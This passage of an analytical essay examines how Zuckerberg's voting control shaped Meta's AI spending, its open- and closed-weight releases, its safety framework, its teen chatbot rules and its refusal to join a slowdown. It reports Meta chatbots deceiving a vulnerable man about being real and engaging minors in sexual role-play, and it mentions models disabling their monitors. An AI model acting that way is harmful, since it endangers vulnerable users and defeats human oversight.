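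Zuckerberg gave investors much of what they wanted on staff and data centres but refused them on Reality Labs, the project he cared about most. He announced 11,000 job cuts on 9 November, or 13% of the staff, and another 10,000 the following March. Capital spending in 2023 was about $28 billion, well below the forecast. But Reality Labs' annual loss rose from under $14 billion to about $16 billion, more than three times the limit Gerstner had asked for.

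The letter's own effect is hard to judge, because Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet also cut thousands of jobs that winter and Meta's revenue was shrinking. Zuckerberg probably learned little from the letter that he could not see in the share price. If Altimeter could also have threatened to contest a board election, the metaverse would have been the obvious target.

Some of the spending that investors disliked in 2022 later proved useful for AI. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta had ordered about twice as many graphics chips as it needed for recommending videos, and the spare capacity helped it train language models. If a board had forced deeper cuts to data centres in 2022 because investors wanted to save money, it might have slowed Llama.

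The second protest came after Meta's results of 29 October 2025. Meta narrowed its capital spending forecast for that year from $66–72 billion to $70–72 billion. Susan Li, its finance chief, said Meta's need for computing power had "continued to expand meaningfully", and that spending would grow by a notably larger amount in 2026 than in 2025. The shares fell about 11% the next day. Newsday reported that analysts, who expected capital spending of $97 billion in 2026, were less worried than shareholders seemed to be.

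This time Meta kept spending. It sold $30 billion of bonds the day after the results, and in January it announced a 2026 budget well above analysts' expectations. It found some of the money by paying less to shareholders. According to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026), Meta bought back $26.3 billion of its own stock in 2025 but then bought none for four quarters in a row. In October 2026, four years after Altimeter had asked for cuts at Reality Labs, Meta also said it would move money from that division to AI.

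Zuckerberg's control was the same during both protests, but Meta's revenue was falling in the autumn of 2022 and growing by 26% three years later. Dispersed owners would also have found it much easier to demand cuts from a shrinking company than from a growing one.

### What investors objected to

Investors apparently accepted very large AI budgets when they could see where the income would come from, so the size of Meta's budget does not seem to have been their main complaint. The day after Meta's October 2025 results, Alphabet's shares rose even though it had also raised its spending forecast, and Amazon's jumped a day later. Both companies had growing cloud computing sales. In January 2026 Meta forecast spending of $115 to $135 billion, far more than in 2025, and its shares rose about 10% because it also forecast strong revenue.

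Analysts' comments fit this explanation, since their complaints are about profit rather than dangerous models. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* warned of an "avalanche" of AI costs in 2025 but judged the company's stock fairly valued because its advertising business was doing well. In August 2026 Sharma and Kyal (2026) noted that investors were paying more attention to spending discipline. Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut quotes, said before the October results that investors still wanted to know how the spending would earn them returns.

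The market's reaction to the October 2026 results is harder to interpret. Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading but were down about 3% by the next morning. *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat* (Moadel, 2026) attributed the drop to the spending forecast, but other news could have contributed. A New Mexico judge had just ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal, a penalty that Meta plans to appeal and that is much larger than the state's earlier award over harm to children. Meta (2026) also reported an operating margin of 20%, half that of a year before, though the margin would have been about 35% without a $10 billion settlement with other states over youth safety.

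Pressure to earn money from AI can make a company safer or more dangerous. It might lead Meta to cancel a reckless project that would never make money, or to launch a product before its safety team had finished testing it.

### Paying for AI without giving up votes

By late 2025 Meta had decided that its own income would not cover its plans for AI. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that forecasts managers gave the board in May 2026 showed a need to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years. Selling Class A shares would have reduced Zuckerberg's voting power. He told a committee of three directors, Kimmitt, Songhurst and Tony Xu, that he would not support a large share sale that did so.

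The talks took eight months and 33 committee meetings. According to a shareholders' complaint described in *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026), Zuckerberg at one point asked for a pay package and 20 new non-voting shares for every existing share, and the committee called this "excessive". Gerut adds that committee members discussed resigning if they could not reach a settlement. They eventually agreed that each shareholder would receive one non-voting Class C share for every share already held. Meta can then sell more Class C shares, or use them to pay staff, without affecting Zuckerberg's voting majority.

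This is the best-documented case of Meta's directors resisting Zuckerberg during the AI boom. They argued with him about his power and his personal terms, but there is no sign that they disputed the plan to spend the money on AI. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice sent to shareholders, records that companies holding Zuckerberg's shares approved the change in writing with 56.1% of the votes, so nobody else needed to vote. The shareholders who sued on 27 October allege that he bullied the committee and that its members were not independent of him. The court has not yet decided these claims.

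Zuckerberg's voting majority was not in immediate danger. Gerut reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary shares before he lost it. He had about 3.4 billion votes, so Meta could have sold roughly 1.2 billion new one-vote shares, at about $600 each, before his share of the votes fell to half. But he also wanted to be able to sell his own shares to fund his philanthropy and pay a proposed California wealth tax.

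In this episode, founder control hindered AI spending. A widely held Meta could have sold ordinary shares without months of negotiation over Mark Zuckerberg's votes. The directors wanted to raise money "before competitors saturate various funding options". In June, Alphabet had announced a plan to sell $80 billion of shares, its first such sale in 21 years, according to The Information.

On 26 October 2026, Meta began raising money under a plan for up to $95 billion, about $60 billion of which was to come from the new non-voting shares (Hoffman, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, 2026). It first offered $22.5 billion of Class A shares, then increased this to $25 billion, at $625 each (EconoTimes, *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share*, 2026). So within days of the shares falling over AI spending, investors were willing to fund that spending by buying more stock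 than Meta had first offered.

Raising the whole $95 billion at that price would have required 152 million new shares. With one vote per share, Zuckerberg's stake and voting power would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.7%. Each sale would have given investors slightly more power over him, but Meta would still have raised the money.

### What each alternative Meta would have spent

If Zuckerberg had stayed, a widely held Meta would probably have spent about as much on AI in total. He would have had the same beliefs and rivals, and investors were prepared to pay as long as revenue grew. An activist might have forced him to shrink Reality Labs in 2023, which would have left more money for AI later. There is perhaps an 85% chance that this company would have planned more than $100 billion of capital spending for 2026.

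The figure is nearer 60% for a Meta under a hired chief executive. That person would have had a strong career reason to match Microsoft and Alphabet, and better AI was already improving Meta's advertising. But Apple shows that a hired manager can stay out of the race, and Meta's lack of a cloud business would have given a cautious board a good argument for a smaller budget. A plan of $80 or $90 billion, still more than Meta spent in 2025, would have been easy to defend.

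The unusual hiring depended much more on Zuckerberg. A hired chief executive could have cited precedents for paying to hire a company's staff without taking it over. In 2024 Microsoft paid about $650 million in a deal that brought it most of the staff of the start-up Inflection, and Google paid about $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI. But the Scale investment was more than five times as large as Google's deal. In the founder-leaves case, there is perhaps a 15% chance of something close to the real hiring spree, including an investment that large and several offers above $100 million.

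In the founder-stays case it is more like 55%. By June 2025 Meta's share price had risen more than sevenfold from its 2022 low, and directors rarely overrule a chief executive with a record like that. The directors might well have bargained over the price of Scale or asked for limits on individual pay. Investors could also have made large stock awards harder to grant, since most outside shareholders appear to have voted against the new stock plan weeks before.

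Without the hiring spree, Meta might not have been a more careful developer. It might have relied on its existing researchers and released more models like Llama 4, or licensed a rival's model as Apple did. If it had licensed one, it would have had no leading model of its own whose weights it could publish or keep private.

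## Changing course: from open to closed and partly back

The researchers Meta hired in 2025 produced a competitive model within a year, and in April 2026 Meta kept its weights private. By late October, Meta had published the weights of a later version but withheld those of a stronger one. An independent board would have had more reason to intervene in these decisions than in the release of Llama 2, because Meta now had models that customers might pay for.

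### From the 2024 essay to the Behemoth talks

In his July 2024 essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg argued that outside developers would improve open models until they caught up with closed ones, and that openness would make AI safer because more people could examine the models. But in an interview that April, he had said Meta would hold back a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible.

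The improvement he predicted did not come. Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, and Meta delayed Behemoth, the largest model in the series. By July the leaders of the new superintelligence lab were reconsidering the open-release policy. According to a New York Times report quoted in Siegler's *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, two people with knowledge of the talks said that Wang and a few colleagues had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. The talks were preliminary, and any change would have needed Zuckerberg's approval.

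A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position was "unchanged" and that it expected to keep training "a mix of open and closed models". Siegler thought this was nonsense, and suspected that people inside Meta were leaking the story to stop the change. On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened.

In 2023 LeCun argued for opening Llama 2, and Zuckerberg sided with him. Two years later Wang was running Meta's most important AI lab, having joined only weeks before the Behemoth talks. Zuckerberg made the final decision both times, so the change of course owed more to new advisers and a failed model than to a shift in who held power. None of the reports describes the board as having a role in it.

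### What Meta published and what it kept

Meta's releases in 2026 were as follows.

| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Weights private; available in Meta's own assistant |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Weights private; paid access for developers |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Weights public under the Apache 2.0 licence |
| Early September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Weights private; Meta would not say whether it would open them |
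| 12 October | Muse Wonder | Weights private; available to developers and in Meta's coding tool, Muse Code |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder Full | Weights private; available to Muse Code subscribers |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Weights public under Meta's own licence, with commercial limits |

Even in April, Meta's policy was only partly closed. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) reported on launch day that Meta planned to release a version of the model under an open-source licence. The same day, Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

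In August he went further when Meta released Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which Fortune (2026) described as the company's most advanced model on the market. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would be published in a few weeks.

In August Meta promised to give away what was then its best model, and it did so in October, more than nine weeks later. Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2 under a new name, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) makes clear. Meta had already replaced that model by the time it gave it away, having released Muse Spark 1.3 and the two Wonder models in the meantime.

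Muse Spark Open also had a more restrictive licence than Muse Glimmer. Meta described the commercial terms as limited, though they allow "many developers" to use the model for free.

### Why Meta closed some models and opened others

Wang, the executive in charge of the first Muse Spark, gave safety as the reason for keeping it closed, saying that checks had made it "not suitable for open sourcing". Meta also published a report on the model's risks, covering the tests before launch and how the company decided to deploy it. A model could plausibly be safe enough to run in Meta's own assistant but too dangerous to release openly.

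But Meta was already planning an open version on the day it launched the closed one, and six months later it published a more advanced model from the same family. If the April model was too dangerous to release openly, something must have changed. Meta says Muse Spark Open had extra safety training and met the thresholds in its written safety framework. Such training helps prevent misuse by ordinary users, but is much less effective against someone willing to retrain the model.

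A better answer may be that the open release added less danger by October. In August BNN Bloomberg described open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek as rivalling the top American systems. A criminal who could already download one of those would have gained little from Meta's. Safety was probably a real reason for the April decision, but probably not the only one.

The evidence that revenue was a motive comes mainly from Meta's later actions. Quartz (2026) reported that in April Meta was considering selling access to selected partners. By July it had a paid tier for developers. Hutchinson (2026) linked this tier to the company's search for ways to make money from AI in *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.1*. The paid tier weakened Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that open release did not undercut Meta's revenue.

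Publishing the weights would have created competition for that business. On the day Muse Spark Open came out, developers could use it through Together AI, Fireworks, Groq and several other hosting companies. If Meta had published its newest model, some of these companies might have sold access to it for less than Meta charged. Keeping Muse Wonder private while opening an older model protects most of the income. Protecting income fits the pattern of releases better than safety does, although this does not prove that money was the motive.

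Performance is a vaguer explanation, because people use the word to mean at least two things. One is that openness had not made Llama better. Siegler argued that outside developers had not put Meta in the lead, while rivals such as DeepSeek may have used Llama to build better models. A company in that position has good reason to stop sharing its best work. The second meaning is that a very good model is worth more if nobody else has it. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in October Wang cited both security and performance as reasons for keeping Muse Wonder proprietary.

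This reason is stronger for October than for April. *Life After Llama*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, noted that the first Muse Spark led in some health and image tasks but fell short in coding and multi-step tasks. It ranked fourth on one index by Meta's own figures, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic had little to learn from it, though Chinese developers might have had more.

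Zuckerberg made the policy argument himself in an essay of more than 6,000 words, published with Muse Glimmer. He warned that everyone else would be worse off if a few people, companies or governments controlled superintelligence, and he wanted advanced AI to be "broadly distributed". ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that he also asked the American government to speed up energy projects and let companies practise distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Fortune, he presented open models as critical to competing with China.

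Zuckerberg made these arguments publicly, but it is unclear how far they drove his decisions. They suited a company that was behind its main rivals, since cheap open models reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, and free distillation helps whoever is catching up. They also don't explain why Meta kept Muse Wonder to itself. If the danger is that a handful of companies will control the most powerful AI, publishing an older model reduces it only modestly.

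European law offers another possible motive, though a weak one. The EU's AI Act exempts developers of genuinely free and open models from some regulatory paperwork (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*). That might have given Meta a small reason to open Muse Glimmer. But the exemption doesn't cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*), so it gave Meta little reason to open its largest ones.

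Meta most likely acted from a combination of these motives. It closed its best model when it had something worth selling and a safety argument for withholding it. It opened smaller and older models to win developers, compete with the Chinese companies and support Zuckerberg's argument in Washington. Siegler had predicted roughly this outcome in July 2025, on commercial grounds.

### The share price on 8 April

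Meta's shares rose 6% during the day it released the closed Muse Spark, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). Investors may have been pleased to see the end of open weights, but the rise alone does not show this.

Some of the rise had nothing to do with Meta. Claw Times, a small news site, put the day's gain at 6.5% and noted that it tracked a broader jump in the market. To estimate the effect of company news, an analyst subtracts the gain that the shares would have made anyway:

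company effect = Meta's gain – (Meta's usual sensitivity × the market's gain)

Suppose Meta's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. The table shows what would be left of the 6.5% for three possible market gains.

| Market's gain | Gain expected for Meta | Left for company news |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 4% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

The sensitivity and the market gains are assumptions, so the last column gives a range. Even the middle figure would be large for a company worth more than a trillion dollars, but it would not be the value of closed weights, because investors learned several things at once that day. Above all, they learned that an expensive new lab had produced a decent model after nine months. They also learned that Meta planned an open version, which should have reduced any gain from secrecy. Newspapers had been reporting since the previous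 July that Meta might close its models, so the share price may already have reflected part of the news.

Meta's shares rose around the time of two later announcements. When the company released Muse Wonder on 12 October, they rose about 4% in afternoon trading, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Meta had not yet said whether it would publish the weights, as Constantin pointed out, so investors evidently did not need a promise of closed weights to welcome a strong model. On 10 August, when Zuckerberg promised to open Meta's best model, the shares were up 1% before the market opened. If investors had strongly disliked open weights, the shares would probably have fallen that morning.

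Each of these figures is too imprecise to be strong evidence on its own, and the August and October ones also include movements in the wider market. Together they suggest that investors cared mainly about the quality of Meta's models. A board guided by the share price would have seen a clear reason to build better models but learned very little about whether to release them.

### What a board answerable to investors would have done

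Meta had few chances to close its models sooner. Muse Spark was its first new AI model in a year, according to *Life After Llama*, so the previous chance was the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. A board worried about rising costs might have asked management to sell access to Llama 4 instead of giving it away. But developers were unimpressed with it even when it was free. Closing it would have annoyed Meta's remaining supporters and brought in little money, and Zuckerberg could have made that case to any sensible director.

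Either alternative company would very probably have kept Muse Spark private in April 2026. The executive in charge of the model cited safety concerns in advising against publishing it, and commercial considerations also favored keeping it private. Directors who overruled him would have taken a risk for no obvious return.

Voting control may have mattered in August, although releasing Muse Glimmer was in itself an easy decision that a board could have made quickly. Meta had trained it partly on Muse Spark's outputs, so the release shared some of the larger model's ability without giving away that model. Meta had also assessed Muse Glimmer for open release, as Davison reported.

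The promise to open Muse Spark 1.2 was different because Meta had begun charging developers only a month earlier, and Zuckerberg was now offering to give away the best model it sold. An independent board would have wanted to know how much revenue Meta would lose and what it would get in return. The directors might have accepted his answer about China and developers. They might also have asked him to promise open models in general, without naming the model or the date.

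Waiting is especially useful because an open release is permanent. A two-month delay loses some goodwill but gives the company time to see whether the model is dangerous, whether customers will pay for it and whether a successor is ready. Meta ended up waiting anyway. A cautious board would probably have reached the October result less dramatically, by putting Muse Wonder on sale first and opening the older model afterwards.

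The estimates below are again rough judgements.

| Decision | Founder stays | Founder leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights of Llama 4 private in April 2025 | 10% | 35% |
| Keep the weights of the first Muse Spark private | 90% | 95% |
| Release a small open model like Muse Glimmer in 2026 | 80% | 60% |
| Promise in August 2026 to open the best model on sale | 40% | 10% |
| Publish Muse Spark 1.2's weights by the end of October 2026 | 55% | 25% |

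The actual Meta and a widely held Meta differ most over Llama 4 and the larger open models, where Zuckerberg's own beliefs strongly influenced the decisions. A hired chief executive would not have had to live up to his 2024 essay supporting open models, and would have had less interest in a public argument with OpenAI and Anthropic. They might still have released a small open model, because it is a cheap way to attract developers.

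Whether a widely held Meta would have changed course less often depends on what counts as a change. Meta's releases show one large shift, from publishing its best models to withholding them and publishing lesser ones, although headlines describe a company that was open, then closed, then open again. The shift was under discussion by July 2025, and poor results and the new chance of revenue would have pushed a widely held Meta towards it too. Meta was still withholding its best model when it fulfilled the August promise, so the promise did not bring a second reversal.

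A board would therefore have steadied Meta's announcements more than its actions. Zuckerberg can publish a manifesto without worrying that investors will hold him to it at the next board election. A chief executive who could lose the job would have made fewer sweeping promises, in 2024 as well as in 2026. That would have been better for developers deciding whether to build on Meta's models. It would not necessarily have been safer, since a company that stuck to the 2024 essay would have released Muse Spark openly in April.

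## Safety rules, chatbots and the refusal to slow down together

Alexandr Wang, who kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026 after checks on its risks, also administers the written policy that governs those checks. An independent board could have changed that arrangement with little difficulty. It might also have changed how freely Meta's chatbots could flirt with teenagers and whether Meta would join its rivals in slowing down, which were more clearly Zuckerberg's own decisions.

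### The written policy

Meta published its first policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, in February 2025, following a commitment it had signed in May 2024. Under this policy, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons, and works out "threat scenarios", the steps by which someone might use a model to cause each one. It then tests how much the model would help and uses the result to set the model's risk level. On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced this policy with a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), called it more rigorous.

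| Risk level | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and safeguards cannot prevent it: stop development | Further development could contribute substantially to a scenario, or release would uniquely enable one: continue only with adequate safeguards |
| High | The model would help significantly with a scenario: do not release | Release could contribute substantially to a scenario: release only once safeguards reduce the risk to moderate |
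| Moderate or lower | The model would not help significantly: release | The model could not contribute substantially: release |

The 2026 policy drops the blunt instructions to stop development and not to release, but the rules changed less than the wording. Both versions allow Meta to release a high-risk model once safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. The 2026 text allows further development of a critical model only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate, although the summary table uses the vaguer phrase "within acceptable levels". Both versions limit the security around a critical model's weights to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

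In other ways the new policy is stricter. The Center for AI Policy had criticised the first version for covering only deliberate misuse and for using the unclear word "uniquely". Meta could argue that its model did not uniquely enable a crime if another company's model offered the same help. The 2026 version adds loss of control, which includes a model disabling the systems that monitor it. It also counts a danger as new if people could not have caused it without general-purpose AI, whereas the first version compared the danger with what all existing tools made possible. Meta can therefore less easily justify a dangerous release by pointing to one from a Chinese developer.

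The first policy left the release decision to "a leadership team", while the second gives responsibility to the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. They assign the risk level, and either of them can demand more tests or approve the model, although the policy also says deployment needs the chief AI officer's approval. The director works under the chief AI officer. Wang, the chief AI officer, runs the division that builds the models, and also helps to rate their danger and approves their release. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy, but the reports go to an internal compliance team and the same two officers.

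The board's role is to oversee "product and regulatory compliance" in general, but the policy gives directors no vote on a model's risk level or its release. A board independent of Zuckerberg could have required a committee of directors to approve any model rated high or critical, and asked for employees' complaints to go to it too. Neither step would have cost much or delayed an ordinary release. A widely held Meta would probably have had similar risk levels, because specialists write them and other developers signed the same commitments.

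### Chatbots for teenagers

Meta's rules on sexual conversations between its chatbots and children are the clearest test of whether ordinary reputational risk would have moved an independent board. Any director can understand the risk of such conversations, while few can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Meta was warned repeatedly. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about the company's chatbots in September 2023, as Meta was launching AI characters based on celebrities. That December, New Mexico filed its suit over harm to children. On 31 January 2024, Zuckerberg testified to a Senate committee about the sexual exploitation of children online. At the time, Meta was preparing or releasing companion chatbots, and its AI products were open to users aged 13 and over.

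Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) described internal messages from that period, which became public when New Mexico filed them in court in January 2026. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to market a product that created under-age romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block this.

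In February an employee said Zuckerberg believed that chatbots should be barred from sexually explicit conversations with teenagers, at least the younger ones, and that adults should not have romances with characters under 18. According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its approach in terms of choice and non-censorship. In March two employees discussed his rejection of parental controls. One wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that managers in the AI division had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

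Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, thought the approach unwise. In an email he asked whether Meta really wanted to be known for sexual chatbots that teenagers used, and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) cites two people who had worked on the chatbots. They recalled that in 2024 Zuckerberg scolded managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made them boring. Meta had no comment on this.

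Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents that Reuters described, so the evidence of his views is second-hand. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused New Mexico of cherry-picking and pointed out that even the selected messages show Zuckerberg ordering limits on explicit conversations with younger users and on under-age characters for adults. That is true, but Stone's reply does not address the claim about parental controls, which matters most for judging the effect of Zuckerberg's power. That claim rests on what AI managers apparently told their colleagues he had decided.

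Meta changed its chatbots' behaviour and rules only after journalists exposed problems with them. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal found that the chatbots would engage in sexual role-play with users of any age. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta then changed the chatbots' behaviour, and that staff in several departments had reportedly raised concerns. In August Jeff Horwitz of Reuters revealed more than 200 pages of internal rules that allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said the passages were mistakes that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

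The next day Hawley (2025), one of the two senators who had complained about Llama, ordered Meta to preserve its records for an investigation. Meta corrected the rules that had caused the scandal but still allowed its chatbots to flirt with adults and give them false information. Horwitz reported that a Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie told Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old whose mind had weakened after a stroke, that it was real and invited him to an address in New York. In March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train there, and he died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

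In January 2026 Meta withdrew AI companions from teenagers while it built a new version. The New Mexico judge made part of this a legal duty in August 2026. The judge found, in a judgment published by New Mexico Courts, that Meta should have expected adolescents to use chatbots mischievously or maliciously. He or she ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in the state from having romantic or sexualised conversations with the chatbots, and to stop adults from acting out such conversations involving minors.

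Of all Meta's AI decisions, refusing parental controls is the one where Zuckerberg's control most probably made the company more dangerous. His senior researchers supported him over Llama 2, but in this case the heads of child safety and global safety and the company's most senior policy executive were worried. A state had already sued, and an off switch for parents would have cost little. Even directors who cared only about the company would have had enough reason to insist on one if they believed Clegg's prediction about the backlash.

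The directors would also have had to know about the dispute, and no public document shows that anyone took it to the board. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the rules that Reuters exposed, so anyone summarizing them for the directors might have reported that everything was in order. Clegg was senior enough to go to the directors, but he had little reason to because they could not overrule Zuckerberg. In a widely held Meta, such an appeal could have succeeded, and Zuckerberg might have given way to avoid it.

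If Zuckerberg had stayed as chief executive, a widely held Meta would perhaps have had a 55% chance of giving parents an off switch in the first half of 2024. Under a hired chief executive, the chance would have been about 80%, because staff had already asked for the switch and Zuckerberg was apparently the main obstacle. The sexual role-play might have lasted longer in either case. Meta could have banned it, but Stone admitted that the company had enforced its existing rules inconsistently.

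### The call for a slowdown

The argument in September 2026 was about a much larger danger, that AI might become too powerful for people to control before anyone knew how to make it safe. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one developer would change who led the field but achieve little else. Anthropic wanted several well-funded labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped.

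At the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the American government, in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case this became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist.

In September Amodei proposed that developers coordinate to slow progress, with shared standards, independent evaluators and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. Altman said he wanted capabilities to advance more slowly than they otherwise would, not to stop, according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia thought a company should slow down if its own work was getting out of control, but rejected predictions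 that AI would destroy humanity.

Zuckerberg replied on X that each lab already had the incentive and the ability to go at a safe pace. He argued that people would not want agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) that worked against them, so a lab that neglected alignment would fall behind, and that labs also faced "significant liability" for harm. He gave the example of Meta's personal agent, Muse, which Business Times reported the company had held back for several months to make it safer and more secure. He stressed that Meta had not waited for other labs to do the same.

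Zuckerberg supported some safety measures. He called outside testing and auditing "industry best practice" and wanted more independent evaluators. ABC News reported that he also urged labs to spend most of their computing power on serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. Ten days later, he told NBC News that too much of the discussion was "filled with doom" and that he was optimistic about the future (Reuters, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026).

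His argument works best for a product like the Muse agent. Meta runs it, customers can abandon it, and a court could hold the company responsible if the agent emptied someone's bank account. The argument is much weaker for a model whose weights a criminal has downloaded, because Meta would probably not have to pay for the damage. It fails for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth. Customers also can't punish a danger they haven't noticed, and the chatbot rules stayed in place for more than a year although safety staff had objected from the start.

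### What one refusal does to an agreement

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. As in the race to spend on data centres, each company does better by pressing ahead whatever its rivals do. But labs that seriously fear a catastrophe may face an easier problem. Each would prefer to slow down if the others did, so they mainly need a way to verify that everyone has slowed down.

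Amodei's position seems to be of this second kind, but Zuckerberg's is not. A chief executive who thinks the danger is small has no reason to slow down even if every rival has, and better verification would not change his mind.

Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, applied the problem to Meta, arguing that a coordinated effort is doomed if one party does not comply. Suppose the leading labs would develop some dangerous capability in six months, and Meta, three months behind, would need nine. If the leaders agree to take twelve months and Meta continues at its usual speed, Meta will get there first. Leaders who foresaw this might still agree to take nine months, but no longer.

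In this example, the other labs can still slow down if one refuses, but only for as long as the refuser needs to catch up. Meta's refusal therefore mattered more once Muse Wonder had brought it close to the front in October 2026 than when its models were well behind. Chinese developers' models were also close, so they would still have limited a slowdown if Meta had agreed, which is why Anthropic had insisted on the participation of labs in several countries.

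Zuckerberg is right that a lab can slow down without anyone's agreement, and delaying a faulty product protects the lab's users whatever its rivals do. But if a lab delays a dangerous capability by itself, the only effect may be that someone else develops it first. The lab might still gain time to make its own version safer, and its example might make others more willing to follow.

### Three companies that delayed by themselves

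OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed work that autumn without a joint agreement. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. On 30 November Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

| Company | What it delayed | For how long | Reason given |
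|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Release of the Muse agent | Several months | Safety and security work |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved; a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November | Poor results in alignment tests |
| Anthropic | Training of its next large model | At least six weeks | More time for security and alignment; no incident |

Meta and OpenAI held back products they had already developed. Both had commercial reasons, since an agent that leaks its users' data or a model that deceives them would drive customers away. These delays support Zuckerberg's claim that labs will fix faults out of self-interest, and show that his decision was not unusual.

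Anthropic, by contrast, postponed training a more capable model before anyone had found a fault in it, so it gave up time in the race without repairing a product. A joint slowdown would require this kind of delay from everyone, probably for longer, and Zuckerberg's example does not show that Meta would delay in this way. The evidence for the length and purpose of Meta's delay is also mainly Zuckerberg's own statement, made while he was arguing against outside control, and large products often run late for several reasons at once.

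### Whether a widely held Meta could have joined

Competition law would have worried any board. An agreement between rivals to hold back products looks much like an agreement to restrict supply, which American antitrust law generally forbids. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Good intentions are not a complete defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled against engineers who argued that they had banned competitive bidding to protect public safety.

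Amodei suggested a narrow government waiver so that labs could coordinate on specific safety issues. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said his company didn't think it needed one and had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Sharing test methods is legally much safer than agreeing to delay a model, so Lehane's confidence may not extend to a real slowdown. A waiver also looked unlikely that week, because on 14 September President Trump telephoned Huang during a public event and called the warnings about AI taking over "a hoax".

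A careful board would probably have refused to sign a binding agreement without a waiver or a new law. But it could have let the chief executive praise Amodei's proposal, accept outside evaluators and ask Congress to impose the same limits on everyone. Altman, Hassabis and Musk had publicly supported the proposal, which is far easier than keeping to a timetable.

Investors would have been a second obstacle. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to AI. If a slowdown reduced the value of those shares by a tenth, a fund that owned the whole market would lose about 4%. For the slowdown to be worthwhile on financial grounds alone, it would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that halved the market by eight percentage points. So diversified investors, who in theory have the most reason to fear a catastrophe, also had a lot of money invested in rapid AI progress. Their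 losses might be smaller if all the labs slowed together, since each could spend less on keeping up with the others, but a delay by Meta alone would not bring that saving.

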